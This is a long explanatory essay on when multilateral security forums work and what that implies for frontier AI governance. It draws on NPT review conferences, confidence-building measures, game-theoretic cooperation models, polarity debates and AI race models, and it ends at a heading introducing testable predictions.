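# Multilateral forums for frontier AI governance and the conditions that make them workable

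## What a multilateral security forum is and what would make one workable

A multilateral security forum is a standing or recurring setting in which three or more states negotiate or exchange information, under agreed rules, about something that could seriously harm them all. States have set up such forums for nuclear weapons, missile exports and disputed borders. Some produced agreements that rivals kept, while others have met for years and achieved very little. Since about 2020, researchers have been asking whether such a forum could work for AI, and lately for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these systems.

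Much of the dispute is about which countries must take part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward AI far beyond human ability. Those two states would be the only initial members of its governing council, and it favours having few parties so that the agreement stays flexible. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead favours open consultation platforms where all countries help set the agenda and the rules, modelled on the UN climate convention and the World Trade Organization. It lists the difficulty of coordination among the obstacles, and both of its models have that problem.

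In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider global treaties elusive and a deal between two powers too narrow, because the European Union and others also have significant capability and private companies may matter as much as states. They propose an "AI cartel", a small club of leading states and firms that sets standards and makes access to advanced military AI conditional on meeting them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) is more pessimistic about any global arrangement given present mistrust, and recommends starting with domestic rules, bilateral agreements and consortia of AI laboratories. Turbov (2026), at Cambridge's Bennett School, thinks the fixation on Washington and Beijing makes Western policymakers overlook scattered forums that already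 align on using AI for shared problems.

Some of this disagreement is about facts. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes frontier AI as bipolar and urges "bridge powers" to pool their efforts before that structure becomes fixed. Vaynman and Volpe call the landscape "already more multipolar". Both could be right if one counts only the builders of the best systems and the other counts everyone with serious capability. Which count should determine a forum's membership depends on what the forum is supposed to limit.

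### Forums, treaties and organisations

A forum is a recurring meeting. It differs from a treaty, which is a text that legally binds states, and from an organisation, which has staff and a headquarters. A forum can be part of an organisation, operate under a treaty, or exist without either.

*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) gives more exact definitions. A formal intergovernmental organisation, such as NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), rests on a treaty and works through a permanent secretariat. An informal one, such as the G20, repeatedly brings together high-level representatives of three or more states, with shared expectations but no treaty or secretariat. Ad hoc conferences are excluded because they carry no expectation of another meeting. A formal *forum* needs a mandate, a defined membership and a decision rule, which is less than Vabulas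 and Snidal require of a formal organisation.

A security forum can be informal without being weak. Vabulas and Snidal found 149 informal organisations created since 1815, and 32% of them deal with security, compared with 4% of formal ones. They argue that states guard their autonomy and secrets most closely where survival is at stake. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for instance, places no legal obligation on its 35 members, yet requires all of them to follow a common export policy for a specified list of equipment. Vabulas and Snidal concede that their count is probably incomplete, since informal bodies that leave few traces are hard to find.

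Membership varies independently of legal form. Under the bilateral 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules against dangerous naval manoeuvres and consulted regularly about them. Small-group arrangements, often called "minilateral", join a few selected states. The Shanghai Five (China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan), for example, began annual summits in 1996 and settled several border disputes without a founding treaty. Universal forums, such as the conference that reviews the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), are open to all or nearly all states.

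### Four levels of "workable"

People who call a forum a success may mean different things. The least demanding test is whether the forum meets. Harder tests are whether its members reach agreement, whether they then comply, and whether the arrangement lasts.

The NPT review conference passes some of these tests and fails others. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states that have them promise to pursue disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the treaty has been in force since 1970, and its 191 parties review it every five years. The conference still meets, and in 2026 it sat for four weeks in New York, but the parties no longer reach agreement. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that this was the third breakdown in a row, after 2015 and 2022. The last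 final document dates from 2010.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the latest failure mainly to the conflict over Iran. Delegations could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's non-compliance with the treaty. When the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, asked for at least a procedural agreement on strengthening the reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. A final document needs unanimity, but that rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2010 conference adopted a document under it.

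Compliance with the treaty is mixed. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, says it has been central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but finds progress on disarmament far harder. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, sees strong verbal support but weak follow-through. The treaty has survived sixteen years of deadlock at its review conferences, and the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that delegations still voiced general support for it. Viet nonetheless called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Anyone citing the NPT as a model or a warning for AI needs to specify whether they mean the treaty or its review conference.

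### Six candidate conditions

Six features of the world recur in explanations of why some forums work.

1. Two dominant powers, or bipolarity: two states far outweigh all others. A bargain between two capitals then covers most of the danger, and each knows whom to watch.
2. Defined alliances: blocs have known members, and the leading state of each can speak for the rest or bring them along. A few negotiators can then commit many states.
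3. Concentrated capability: a few actors hold nearly all of what an agreement would limit. That leaves fewer parties to persuade and inspect, and outsiders cannot easily undo the deal.
4. State authority over developers: a government has the legal and practical power to make AI companies on its territory carry out what it has agreed. A government without that power signs for something it cannot deliver.
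5. A shared fear: rivals dread the same outcome. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes the history of arms control as evidence that extreme common risks can move even rival powers to cooperate.
6. Observable compliance: the parties can tell whether the others are keeping the agreement. The means of telling, from satellites to inspectors, go by the name of verification, and they ease the worry that one side's restraint will hand the other an advantage.

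That worry is about relative gains, what a state gets from a deal compared with what its rivals get. A deal can leave both sides safer and still fail because one of them expects to come out behind. Vaynman and Volpe add a consideration not quite on the list, that their cartel is feasible only if a cheater's secret lead would be short and its advantage limited. If a brief lead in AI could decide a conflict, they expect the temptation to cheat to sink any agreement. Several of the six may depend on this, since even a frightened and well-monitored rival will hesitate if one missed violation would be fatal.

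Some of the conditions can also hold without the others more easily than the nuclear example suggests. For example, two states could dominate AI while dozens of firms inside them hold the capability, or one firm could hold most of the capability in a country whose government has little say over what the firm does.

It also matters whether a condition is necessary, merely helpful, or replaceable. No forum succeeds without a necessary condition, so one clear success without it refutes the claim that it is necessary. A helpful condition only raises the odds of success, so a single case proves little either way. A condition is replaceable if something else can do the same job.

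Observable compliance is a good test of these distinctions. On a panel at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the University of Pennsylvania political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention helped create a strong norm against such weapons despite having no verification regime (*Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). He also thought the lack of verification may have made violations more likely. Verification was therefore not necessary for reaching agreement, but it may still have mattered a good deal for compliance. A claim that some condition is "necessary" should thus specify the level of success it is necessary for.

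States can sometimes make military and civilian versions of a technology easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in Kreps and colleagues' volume recounts that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and civilian space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, military planners had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept their liquid-fuelled launchers above ground. This allowed observers to distinguish the two, although nobody had made the change for arms control. Vaynman and Volpe want governments to create such distinctions deliberately with AI, for example by requiring distinct hardware in military systems.

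Commercial pressure might likewise replace some state authority. According to the same account, American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. But governments had to create those regulated markets first, so commercial pressure can't replace state authority entirely.

### Confidence-building measures and the turn to AI

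Rivals that cannot agree to limit their weapons may still agree on confidence-building measures, which are steps to avoid misreading each other, such as a hotline, advance notice of an exercise or a visit by observers. Unlike arms control, which requires states to give up certain weapons or uses of them, these measures leave arsenals intact, though they may restrict how forces move or how ready they are to fight. The practice grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis, with the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 as an early example, and became a formal concept at the Helsinki conference of 1975.

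Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to military AI but warned that the conditions behind the early measures had changed, and that copying them without adaptation would probably fail. Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out the options in detail in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They feared that militaries would rush unreliable AI systems into service because they expected rivals to do so, and that autonomous vehicles would accidentally cause escalation in contested areas. They proposed, among other measures, an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on Incidents at Sea. Such an agreement has a practical advantage, because outsiders can see how a drone ship behaves even when they cannot read its code.

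They did not expect the Cold War record to repeat itself, because competition today differs in character from the rivalry in which these measures arose, and the measures depend on shared interests. They cited cyberspace, where the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interest in how states behave and efforts to set rules have made little progress. The border measures between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but both sides generally avoided firearms, as earlier agreements required, and CNAS says the norms behind those agreements probably kept the death toll down.

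By 2023 attention had moved from armies to the companies that build the models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop whose proceedings are Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The participants proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation of models, watermarks, joint exercises to find dangerous behaviour, and shared evaluations. Most developers of these models are not governments, they observed, so many measures would need companies at the table, and companies could carry out some of them alone. This is a sharp break with the Cold War, when defence ministries and militaries ran the whole business. (Several participants worked for AI companies, which had an interest in voluntary measures, and the proceedings are a set of proposals that nobody had yet tried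 out between rival states.)

The workshop participants were cautious about hotlines. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a call from the American defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues added that hotlines are harder to make work among three major military powers, because one might exploit crisis communication between the other two. This is a small reason to think the number of powers matters even for the most modest kind of cooperation.

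It is still unclear whether the shared interest exists. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) argued that states will join such measures only if they understand the risks in the same way, and that nobody should take this for granted. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) claims that the major powers are beginning to form a shared understanding of catastrophic risks, though they diverge on almost everything else. Meanwhile, proposals have grown more ambitious. The draft agreement on superintelligence would halt a line of development, which would require far stronger verification and government control over companies than a hotline does.

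### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Theory can explain why a condition should matter and in which direction, but not by how much, and credible theories conflict on whether two powers cooperate more easily than several. Statistics on many agreements can show which conditions usually accompany success, but it is hard to infer causes from them because states tend to found forums where they already expect to agree. Researchers can vary one condition at a time in experiments and war games, but the participants are volunteers or experts with nothing to lose, rather than heads of government.

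Historical cases involve real leaders and real stakes, but there are few of them. The Cold War also combined two powers, firm alliances, government-owned weapons and a shared fear of nuclear war, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the outcomes. How much of this history applies to AI is also disputed. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* argues that the logic of reciprocity behind superpower arms reductions could make the AI race safer. Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" because inspectors at a nuclear plant learned little about a country's other military strengths, whereas inspectors of an AI developer might learn a great deal. The two positions are compatible, because a motive for restraint may transfer from one technology to another even when the method of inspection does not.

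Measurements of who holds AI capability describe the present and go out of date within months. Technical work on verification can show that a check is possible, but whether a government would let inspectors perform it is a different question, as Horowitz told the CNAS panel. The record of actual AI forums is the most direct evidence but also the most recent. It can already show whether states attend and sign, but it shows little so far about whether they comply when compliance requires them to give something up.

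## Theories of how powers, alliances and concentration affect cooperation

No higher authority enforces the promises governments make to each other, a situation political scientists call anarchy. All six candidate conditions are supposed to help rivals cooperate despite this. Scholars developed most of the reasoning behind them between the 1960s and the early 1990s to explain arms races and trade wars, and some of their arguments conflict. For example, having only two powers should make an agreement easier to police but may make it harder to reach.

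*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) divides every problem of cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over which of many possible versions of an arms or trade treaty to adopt, and then have to enforce it. The same condition can help in one phase and hurt in the other. Fearon's main example is how much states care about the future. A state that expects to deal with its rival for decades has a lot to lose by cheating, which makes enforcement easier. But it will also live with the terms for decades, so it has more reason to hold out for better ones.

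### What rivals want and whether they can reciprocate

Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that three circumstances largely decide whether states cooperate: how each state ranks the possible outcomes, whether they expect to meet again, and how many players there are. If two states can each keep a deal or defect from it, there are four possible outcomes, and how the states rank them defines the game they are playing.

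| Game | How each state ranks the outcomes, best first | What repeating the game does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | I defect alone; both cooperate; both defect; I cooperate alone | Helps cooperation |
| Stag Hunt | Both cooperate; I defect alone; both defect; I cooperate alone | Helps cooperation |
| Chicken | I defect alone; both cooperate; I cooperate alone; both defect | May hurt, because each side wants a reputation for never giving way |
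| Deadlock | At least one state prefers that both defect | Nothing, since there is no common interest to realise |
| Harmony | I would rather cooperate alone than defect alone | Nothing, since nobody is tempted to cheat |

Cooperation is hardest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a Stag Hunt, hunters catch the stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. Everyone likes catching the stag together best, so they defect only if they doubt that the others will cooperate.

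The condition of a shared fear is a claim about these rankings. Suppose two governments consider halting a dangerous line of AI development. If each would most like to be the only one that continues, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each believes that its own system would be as dangerous to it as its rival's, continuing alone looks worse than a joint halt, and they are in a Stag Hunt. What they fear therefore matters, because fear of what a rival will do with AI is a reason to race, whereas fear of losing control of the technology is a reason to stop. Two governments can both say they are afraid and mean different things.

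Deadlock, in which the parties have no common interest, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Oye recalls that medical students learn to consider common explanations before rare ones, and the political scientist Harrison Wagner has offered similar advice to analysts of international relations. They should ask whether the two sides in a conflict had any common interest before asking what stopped them from acting on it. When a forum meets for years without result, its members may simply prefer the status quo to any deal on offer, and its design may not be at fault.

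Cooperation depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, studied situations in which whatever makes one state safer makes others less safe. He found cooperation more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating, and when mutual cooperation is valuable and mutual conflict costly. Cooperation is also more likely when each side expects the other to cooperate and when defence has the advantage over attack. The brief but decisive lead in AI that worries Vaynman and Volpe is the worst case by these criteria, because the cheater would gain, and the victim lose, a great deal.

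*Security regimes* (Jervis, 1982) explains why arrangements of mutual restraint are rarer in security than in economics. Security is more competitive, mistakes are less forgivable, and states find it hard to judge how much security they have or need. These arrangements require four conditions. The great powers must prefer a more regulated world to one in which each fends for itself, and each must believe that the others share this preference. None can believe that expansion is the best route to security. All must see war and unrestrained competition as harmful.

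None of these four conditions concerns the number of powers. Jervis's one example of a functioning regime was the Concert of Europe, in which several great powers restrained themselves after Napoleon's defeat and expected the others to do the same. According to Oye, Jervis later concluded that such a concert seems to require a war against a would-be dominant power, and he dated the European one from 1815 to 1854. Attempts at a concert followed both world wars, and both collapsed. The second collapsed just as two powers were pulling far ahead of the rest, so bipolarity did not prevent its collapse.

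The second of Oye's circumstances is the expectation of meeting again, which he calls the shadow of the future. Repetition allows states to answer cooperation with cooperation and cheating with retaliation. States can create repetition where there is little. For example, a $30 billion deal for a billion barrels of oil is less tempting to break if the parties divide it into many small payments and deliveries. They can also link the deal to other business between them, so that a party that cheats on one issue loses something on another.

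But reciprocity has two requirements that are assumed to be met in textbook games. One is recognition, the ability to tell whether the other side has cooperated. Governments may be unable to detect a violation, or may disagree about what counts as one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the principles of détente they had agreed to. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" would be open to the same kind of dispute.

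The other requirement is control, meaning that a government must be able to change its own side's behaviour in response to a rival's. Unlike a single prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma, a government has factions. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the cancellation would reciprocate a rival's restraint. This is the theoretical reason to include state authority over developers among the conditions for a workable forum. A government cannot credibly reciprocate unless it can make its companies pause when the rival pauses and let them resume when the rival resumes.

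Axelrod and Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, which closes the same 1985 symposium, accepts that Oye's three circumstances explain much of the variation between cooperation and discord. It adds that perceptions always matter and are often decisive. Theories built on payoffs explain little about how governments come to perceive those payoffs correctly, so a forum that only exchanges information might still matter if it changes which game its members believe they are playing.

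### The arithmetic of group size

Oye gives three reasons why cooperation becomes harder as the number of players rises. First, finding a common interest and negotiating a deal takes more effort. He contrasts the Cuban Missile Crisis, where two governments had to coordinate, with the summer of 1914, when it was much harder even to identify the states that mattered. Second, a larger group is more likely to include a state that is short-sighted, badly informed or too weak at home to keep its word. Third, abandoning the deal to punish one cheater also hurts everyone who kept it.

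A simple model shows roughly how large these effects are. Each of *N* players receives one unit per round and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor *r* and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who put in nothing. If all contribute, each receives *r*. A player who keeps its unit while the others contribute gets 1 + *r*(*N* − 1)/*N*, which is more than *r* if *N* is larger than *r*. Suppose any defection ends cooperation for good, so everyone keeps their unit from then on and gets 1 per round.

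Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, the value today of one unit in the next round. A discount factor of 0.9 means that the player would accept 0.9 now in place of 1 later, so higher values mean more patience. The one-time gain from cheating is 1 − *r*/*N*. The loss is *r* − 1 in every later round. Setting the gain against the discounted losses shows that cooperation holds if the discount factor is at least

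(*N* − *r*) / (*r*(*N* − 1)).

The table uses *r* = 1.6. The numbers 35 and 191 are the memberships of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the NPT. The last two columns change the assumptions about monitoring.

| Players | Gain from cheating once | Patience needed if others react after one round | Patience needed if others react after four rounds | Chance of a round with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
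| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 90% |
| 35 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 70% |
| 191 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 15% |

Most of the rise in the third column comes early, because a player who contributes gets part of its own contribution back. With two players that part is 0.80, so cheating gains only 0.20. With ten players it is 0.16, and with 35 it is about 0.05. As that part approaches zero, extra players barely change the temptation to cheat, and the threshold levels off at 1/*r*, or 0.625. On this model, moving from two parties to five raises the threshold considerably, but moving from 35 to 191 makes almost no difference.

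Even a required discount factor of 0.62 is not very demanding. If a round is a year, a government that discounts the future at ordinary interest rates has a discount factor well above 0.9 and should cooperate in a group of any size. The number of players starts to matter when governments think the game may end soon. As Oye points out, the discount factor also covers the possibility that the game will change and the benefits will stop. If governments see an even chance each year that somebody will gain a decisive lead in AI and end the game, their discount factor cannot be above 0.5, which is enough for two or three players but too low for five. The case for a very small forum is therefore strongest among people who expect AI to transform the balance of power soon.

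The model also assumes that every player sees every defection after one round and never makes a mistake. Slow detection can hinder cooperation more than a large membership does. If a player can cheat for four rounds before the others react, two players need a discount factor of 0.71 to sustain cooperation, which is higher than 191 players need when they react after one round.

Mistakes about who is cheating do more damage in large groups. Suppose each player has a 1% chance per round of looking like a cheater when it is not. Two players can expect about 50 rounds before the first false alarm, but 35 players can expect only three or four. A large group that ended cooperation at the first alarm would not last long, so large forums need some way to investigate accusations and forgive errors. Experimenters can vary group size and monitoring in the laboratory, which makes this part of the theory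 easier to test than most.

The phrase "equal share" assumes that each contribution is worth less to each player as the group grows. This is reasonable for money, but some goods, such as avoiding a global catastrophe, do not shrink when more people enjoy them. Suppose every contribution is worth 0.8 to each player regardless of group size. The threshold for two players is still 0.25, but for ten it drops to about 0.03, because cheating now destroys a much larger common benefit. Cooperation is then easier in larger groups, but only if the additional members have something to contribute, so adding a state with no advanced AI would not help a deal to limit it, since that state has nothing to give up.

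The size and even the direction of the group effect thus depend on the good in question and on monitoring, which institutions can change. The Coordinating Committee (CoCom), through which Western allies restricted sales of military technology to the Soviet Union, kept an agreed list of banned exports. Oye observes that the list defined what counted as defection, so members did not need to retaliate over anything not on it. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) treats an institution as an investment that speeds up the game by helping members spot violations sooner and settle disputes faster. This corresponds to moving from the fourth column of the table to the third. However, Oye notes that founding an institution itself takes a lot of cooperation.

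Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal turned similar reasoning into a set of conjectures in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They expected bodies with many members to be more centralised and less flexible, and to give each member less control. Membership should be restrictive if the main problem is cheating, but broader if it is how to divide the gains, since more members allow more trades. Uncertainty about the future calls for flexible rules. On this view, fast-moving technology and a strong temptation to cheat would both favour a small club, roughly as in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Disputes over who benefits from AI would favour broader membership, as in the proposals for open platforms.

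### Two powers or several

The debate about polarity was originally about whether a world of two great powers is more stable than a world of several. Kenneth Waltz argued that it is in his 1964 essay *The Stability of a Bipolar World* and again in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He reasoned that each of two dominant powers knows the other is its main threat and depends mainly on its own efforts, because no ally is strong enough to change the balance much. With several powers, a state can miscalculate who will fight on which side, get dragged into an ally's war, or leave a threat for another state to deal with. Waltz (2000) repeated that as the number of powers grows, their relative capabilities become more uncertain, and that it is hard to estimate how strong and cohesive a coalition will be.

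Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, came to the opposite conclusion, that a system becomes more stable as the number of independent powers grows. They called a system stable if it keeps its essential characteristics, no member becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. Each additional power creates more possible relationships, from one pair with two powers to ten with five and 45 with ten. Two states that quarrel over one issue may need each other on another, and these cross-cutting ties restrain them. More powers also divide each state's attention. Two powers can each focus entirely on the other, but with *N* equal powers the average share of attention for any one rival is 1/(*N* − 1), or 25% with five powers and 11% with ten. An arms build-up by one of them is therefore less likely to provoke an immediate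 response.

Both sides of this debate were about war and peace, not forums. In Waltz's account, two powers can stay at peace by arming against each other, without agreeing on anything. The absence of a war between the superpowers after 1945 is therefore evidence that bipolarity is stable, but not that it helps states negotiate. A stable balance might even make a forum less urgent. Likewise, cross-cutting ties might prevent a war among ten powers without making it easier for them to sign a treaty.

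For forums, though, Waltz's argument suggests that two powers should find it easier to recognise a violation and identify who committed it, which fits the reasoning about group size. Deutsch and Singer's argument suggests that two powers will watch each other too closely to share gains.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) shows that states' worry about relative gains hinders cooperation mainly when there are only two states, and that its effect drops quickly once there are more. Waltz had argued that insecure states worry about relative gains, and many scholars took this to be a general obstacle to cooperation.

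For example, suppose a state values a deal at its own gain minus 0.7 times the average gain of its competitors (the numbers here are invented). A deal between states A and B would give A 3 units and B 5. If they are the only two states, A values the deal at 3 − (0.7 × 5) = −0.5 and refuses, even though the deal would make it better off.

If A and B are instead two of ten equal competitors, and the other eight gain nothing, the average gain of A's nine competitors is only 5/9, or about 0.56. A therefore values the same deal at about 2.6 and accepts. B still gains more than A, but both gain relative to the other eight. The factor that weakens A's concern about B, 1/(*N* − 1), also appears in Deutsch and Singer's argument about attention.

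The relief comes from the states outside the deal, so it does not extend to every multilateral deal. If all ten states signed one agreement and gained 4 each, A would value it at 4 − 2.8 = 1.2, the same as an equal deal in a world of two. Adding states that nobody worries about does not help either. Suppose A gives B 90% of its attention and spreads the other 10% over the remaining eight. The original deal is now worth 3 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 5) = −0.15 to A, and it refuses again. For the purposes of Snidal's argument, a world of a hundred states is still bipolar if two of them care only about each other. Enlarging a forum would not in itself ease a rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

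Two states can also reach agreement. If B passed half a unit to A, A would gain 3.5 and B 4.5, and both would accept. A moderate concern for relative gains therefore creates a bargaining problem that a suitable division can solve. Every division fails only when states care about nothing except the gap between them, because any change in the gap then helps one state as much as it hurts the other. How much a given pair of rivals cares about relative gains is an open question, and the answer may differ by topic. A hotline shifts the balance of power very little, but a cap on the size of AI systems could shift it a good deal.

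Together, Snidal's argument and the group-size model imply that bipolarity makes a deal easier to enforce but its gains harder to divide. Two powers should therefore struggle to reach agreements but keep them fairly well, whereas many powers might agree more readily and comply less.

### Alliances as a way to reduce the numbers

Defined alliances seem to give a large group the benefits of a small one, mostly through leadership within each alliance. Thirty-five separate states form 595 pairs that might each need an understanding, while two blocs form only one. But each bloc must also agree within itself. Blocs of 18 and 17 members contain 289 internal pairs, so if every ally has to settle with every other, the total is 290, about half the original number. If each bloc has a leader who deals with its followers one by one, the total falls to 34: one link between the leaders and 33 between leaders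 and followers. The reduction is much smaller if a leader has to persuade every follower afresh on every issue.

How clearly a bloc is defined, as well as its size, matters. Waltz complained that outsiders cannot easily judge how cohesive coalitions are. Known members and a recognised leader reduce this uncertainty, and the other side can hold the leader responsible for its allies' actions.

Oye describes how, under the alliances of 1914, retaliating against one member amounted to retaliating against all, so the alliances spread defection instead of containing it. Blocs combine many small quarrels into one large one, which is useful if the two leaders can settle it but very dangerous if they can't.

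*Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* (Crawford and Vu, 2021) argues that states sometimes pursue arms limitation deals to divide their adversaries. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 illustrates the danger. Britain negotiated separately with Germany only two months after joining France and Italy in a common front against German rearmament, and the French were furious. A government that is offered a deal to limit AI has to consider how the deal would affect its alliances as well as its security. Allies who fear a separate deal may try to block talks that would benefit everyone.

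Another weakness is that members of the bloc can free-ride. Stone and colleagues observe that France did not become much less safe when de Gaulle withdrew it from NATO's military cooperation, because the other allies could not feasibly withhold their protection. A leader that cannot exclude a disobedient ally has limited power to win its cooperation. For AI, that power would depend largely on whether the leading state controls something its allies need, such as access to models or chips, and is willing to withhold it.

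Alliances help cooperation most when their membership is clear, their leader has leverage, and their members have no great fear that the leader will betray them. The theory gives no reason to think there must be exactly two alliances, and three cohesive blocs would form only three pairs.

### When a few actors hold the capability

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why groups underprovide public goods, which nobody can be kept from enjoying. Each member would rather let the others pay. Olson's exception is the "privileged group", in which at least one member values the good enough to pay the whole cost alone. Suppose a monitoring system costs 100 and benefits everyone. If the largest state values it at 120, that state will build it even if nobody helps.

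In the 1970s, scholars of trade built on this to argue that an open world economy needs one dominant state, or hegemon. Stone and colleagues consider this idea, known as hegemonic stability theory, rather thoroughly discredited, with little empirical support. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989) addresses critics' objections to three of the theory's premises: that free trade is the best policy for a hegemon, that it is a public good, and that only a privileged group can supply it.

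Snidal challenged the last of these premises in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). Suppose the largest state declines until it values the monitoring system at only 60, while a second state has risen and also values it at 60. Neither will pay the cost of 100 alone. If they split it equally, each pays 50 for something it values at 60, so both gain even if no other state contributes. Snidal called such a set a *k*-group, where *k* is the smallest number of states that can gain by cooperating without the rest. The hegemon's decline has raised *k* from one to two, but cooperation is still possible and may even be fairer and more productive than before.

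But two providers face a strategic problem that a single provider does not, because each would prefer the other to contribute more. *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (Hovi and Rasch, 1986) agrees with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but finds his argument ill-founded and offers a different model to support the claim. The general conclusion therefore still seems fairly secure. A few large players can substitute for a hegemon, so long as they can agree on how to share the burden.

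Concentration also affects the kind of cooperation that results. In Stone and colleagues' model, a leading state chooses a coalition and demands a certain level of effort from it. The other states then decide how much to contribute, and some refuse to join if the leader demands too much. A contribution from a large state produces more than the same effort from a small one, and extra effort brings diminishing returns. The model produces a trade-off between wide membership and deep commitment without assuming one. A very large leader forms a narrow coalition that contributes a lot and builds institutions. Participation generally rises as the leader's strength declines, but the broad coalition that a smaller leader assembles contributes little.

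This would help to explain why people who disagree about the distribution of AI capability also recommend different forums. A small, demanding club looks natural if one or two states are far ahead, but a broad forum with modest commitments may be all that is available if capability is spreading. The model has a single leader rather than two rivals, so applying it to the United States and China is a guess. The choice need not be permanent. Stone and colleagues cite work by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued that agreements often begin with a few committed states and admit others gradually, which protects the original standards from being weakened.

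For agreements that restrict a dangerous technology, the total amount of cooperation may matter less than whether anyone stays out. In Oye's example of a strategic embargo, one supplier outside the deal can give the target everything it needs. In a trade war, by contrast, a country can reduce the number of players by offering market access to one partner and ignoring the rest. An AI agreement would resemble the embargo if a single reckless developer could cause a disaster. It would then have to include at least every state that can build or supply what it restricts, and concentration helps by keeping the number of those states small.

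### What the AI race models add

Most of this theory concerns states deciding whether to keep an existing bargain. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of AI competition without a bargain. Several teams try to be the first to build a transformative system. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, meaning how much they mind losing to each other.

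If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader wants to be as safe as it can be without letting the runner-up win by cutting corners. In equilibrium, its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls by half, the leader raises its safety level to 0.6 and the probability falls to 40%.

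Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because it tends to shrink the leader's lead. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At maximum enmity, the average risk of disaster is then 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 91% with ten. These percentages follow from arbitrary scales and are not real-world estimates, so the pattern is more informative. As in the public-goods model, most of the increase comes with the first few additional teams. The number of teams does not determine the risk by itself, though, because two evenly matched teams can be in more danger than ten with a clear leader.

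Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that information can make an AI race more dangerous, because a team that knows how close its rival is also knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. This is compatible with the case for observable compliance because the two arguments concern different information. Teams in the race model learn about each other's capabilities and have no agreement to monitor, whereas states in a repeated game with an agreement need to learn whether others have kept it. Inspections could reveal both capabilities and compliance, and the resulting trade-off between transparency and security is one of the main difficulties in verifying an AI agreement.

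The model treats each team as a single decision-maker. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study similar races between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). When states replace teams, control becomes a question again, because a government that wants more safety must be able to impose it on the companies that are racing. A model with two states would miss this problem if each state contained several competing companies. Even if the two governments agreed fully, those companies would keep racing until their governments stopped them.

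### Predictions that evidence could test

Several of these arguments make predictions that could turn out to be false. The most useful ones separate theories that are easy to confuse.

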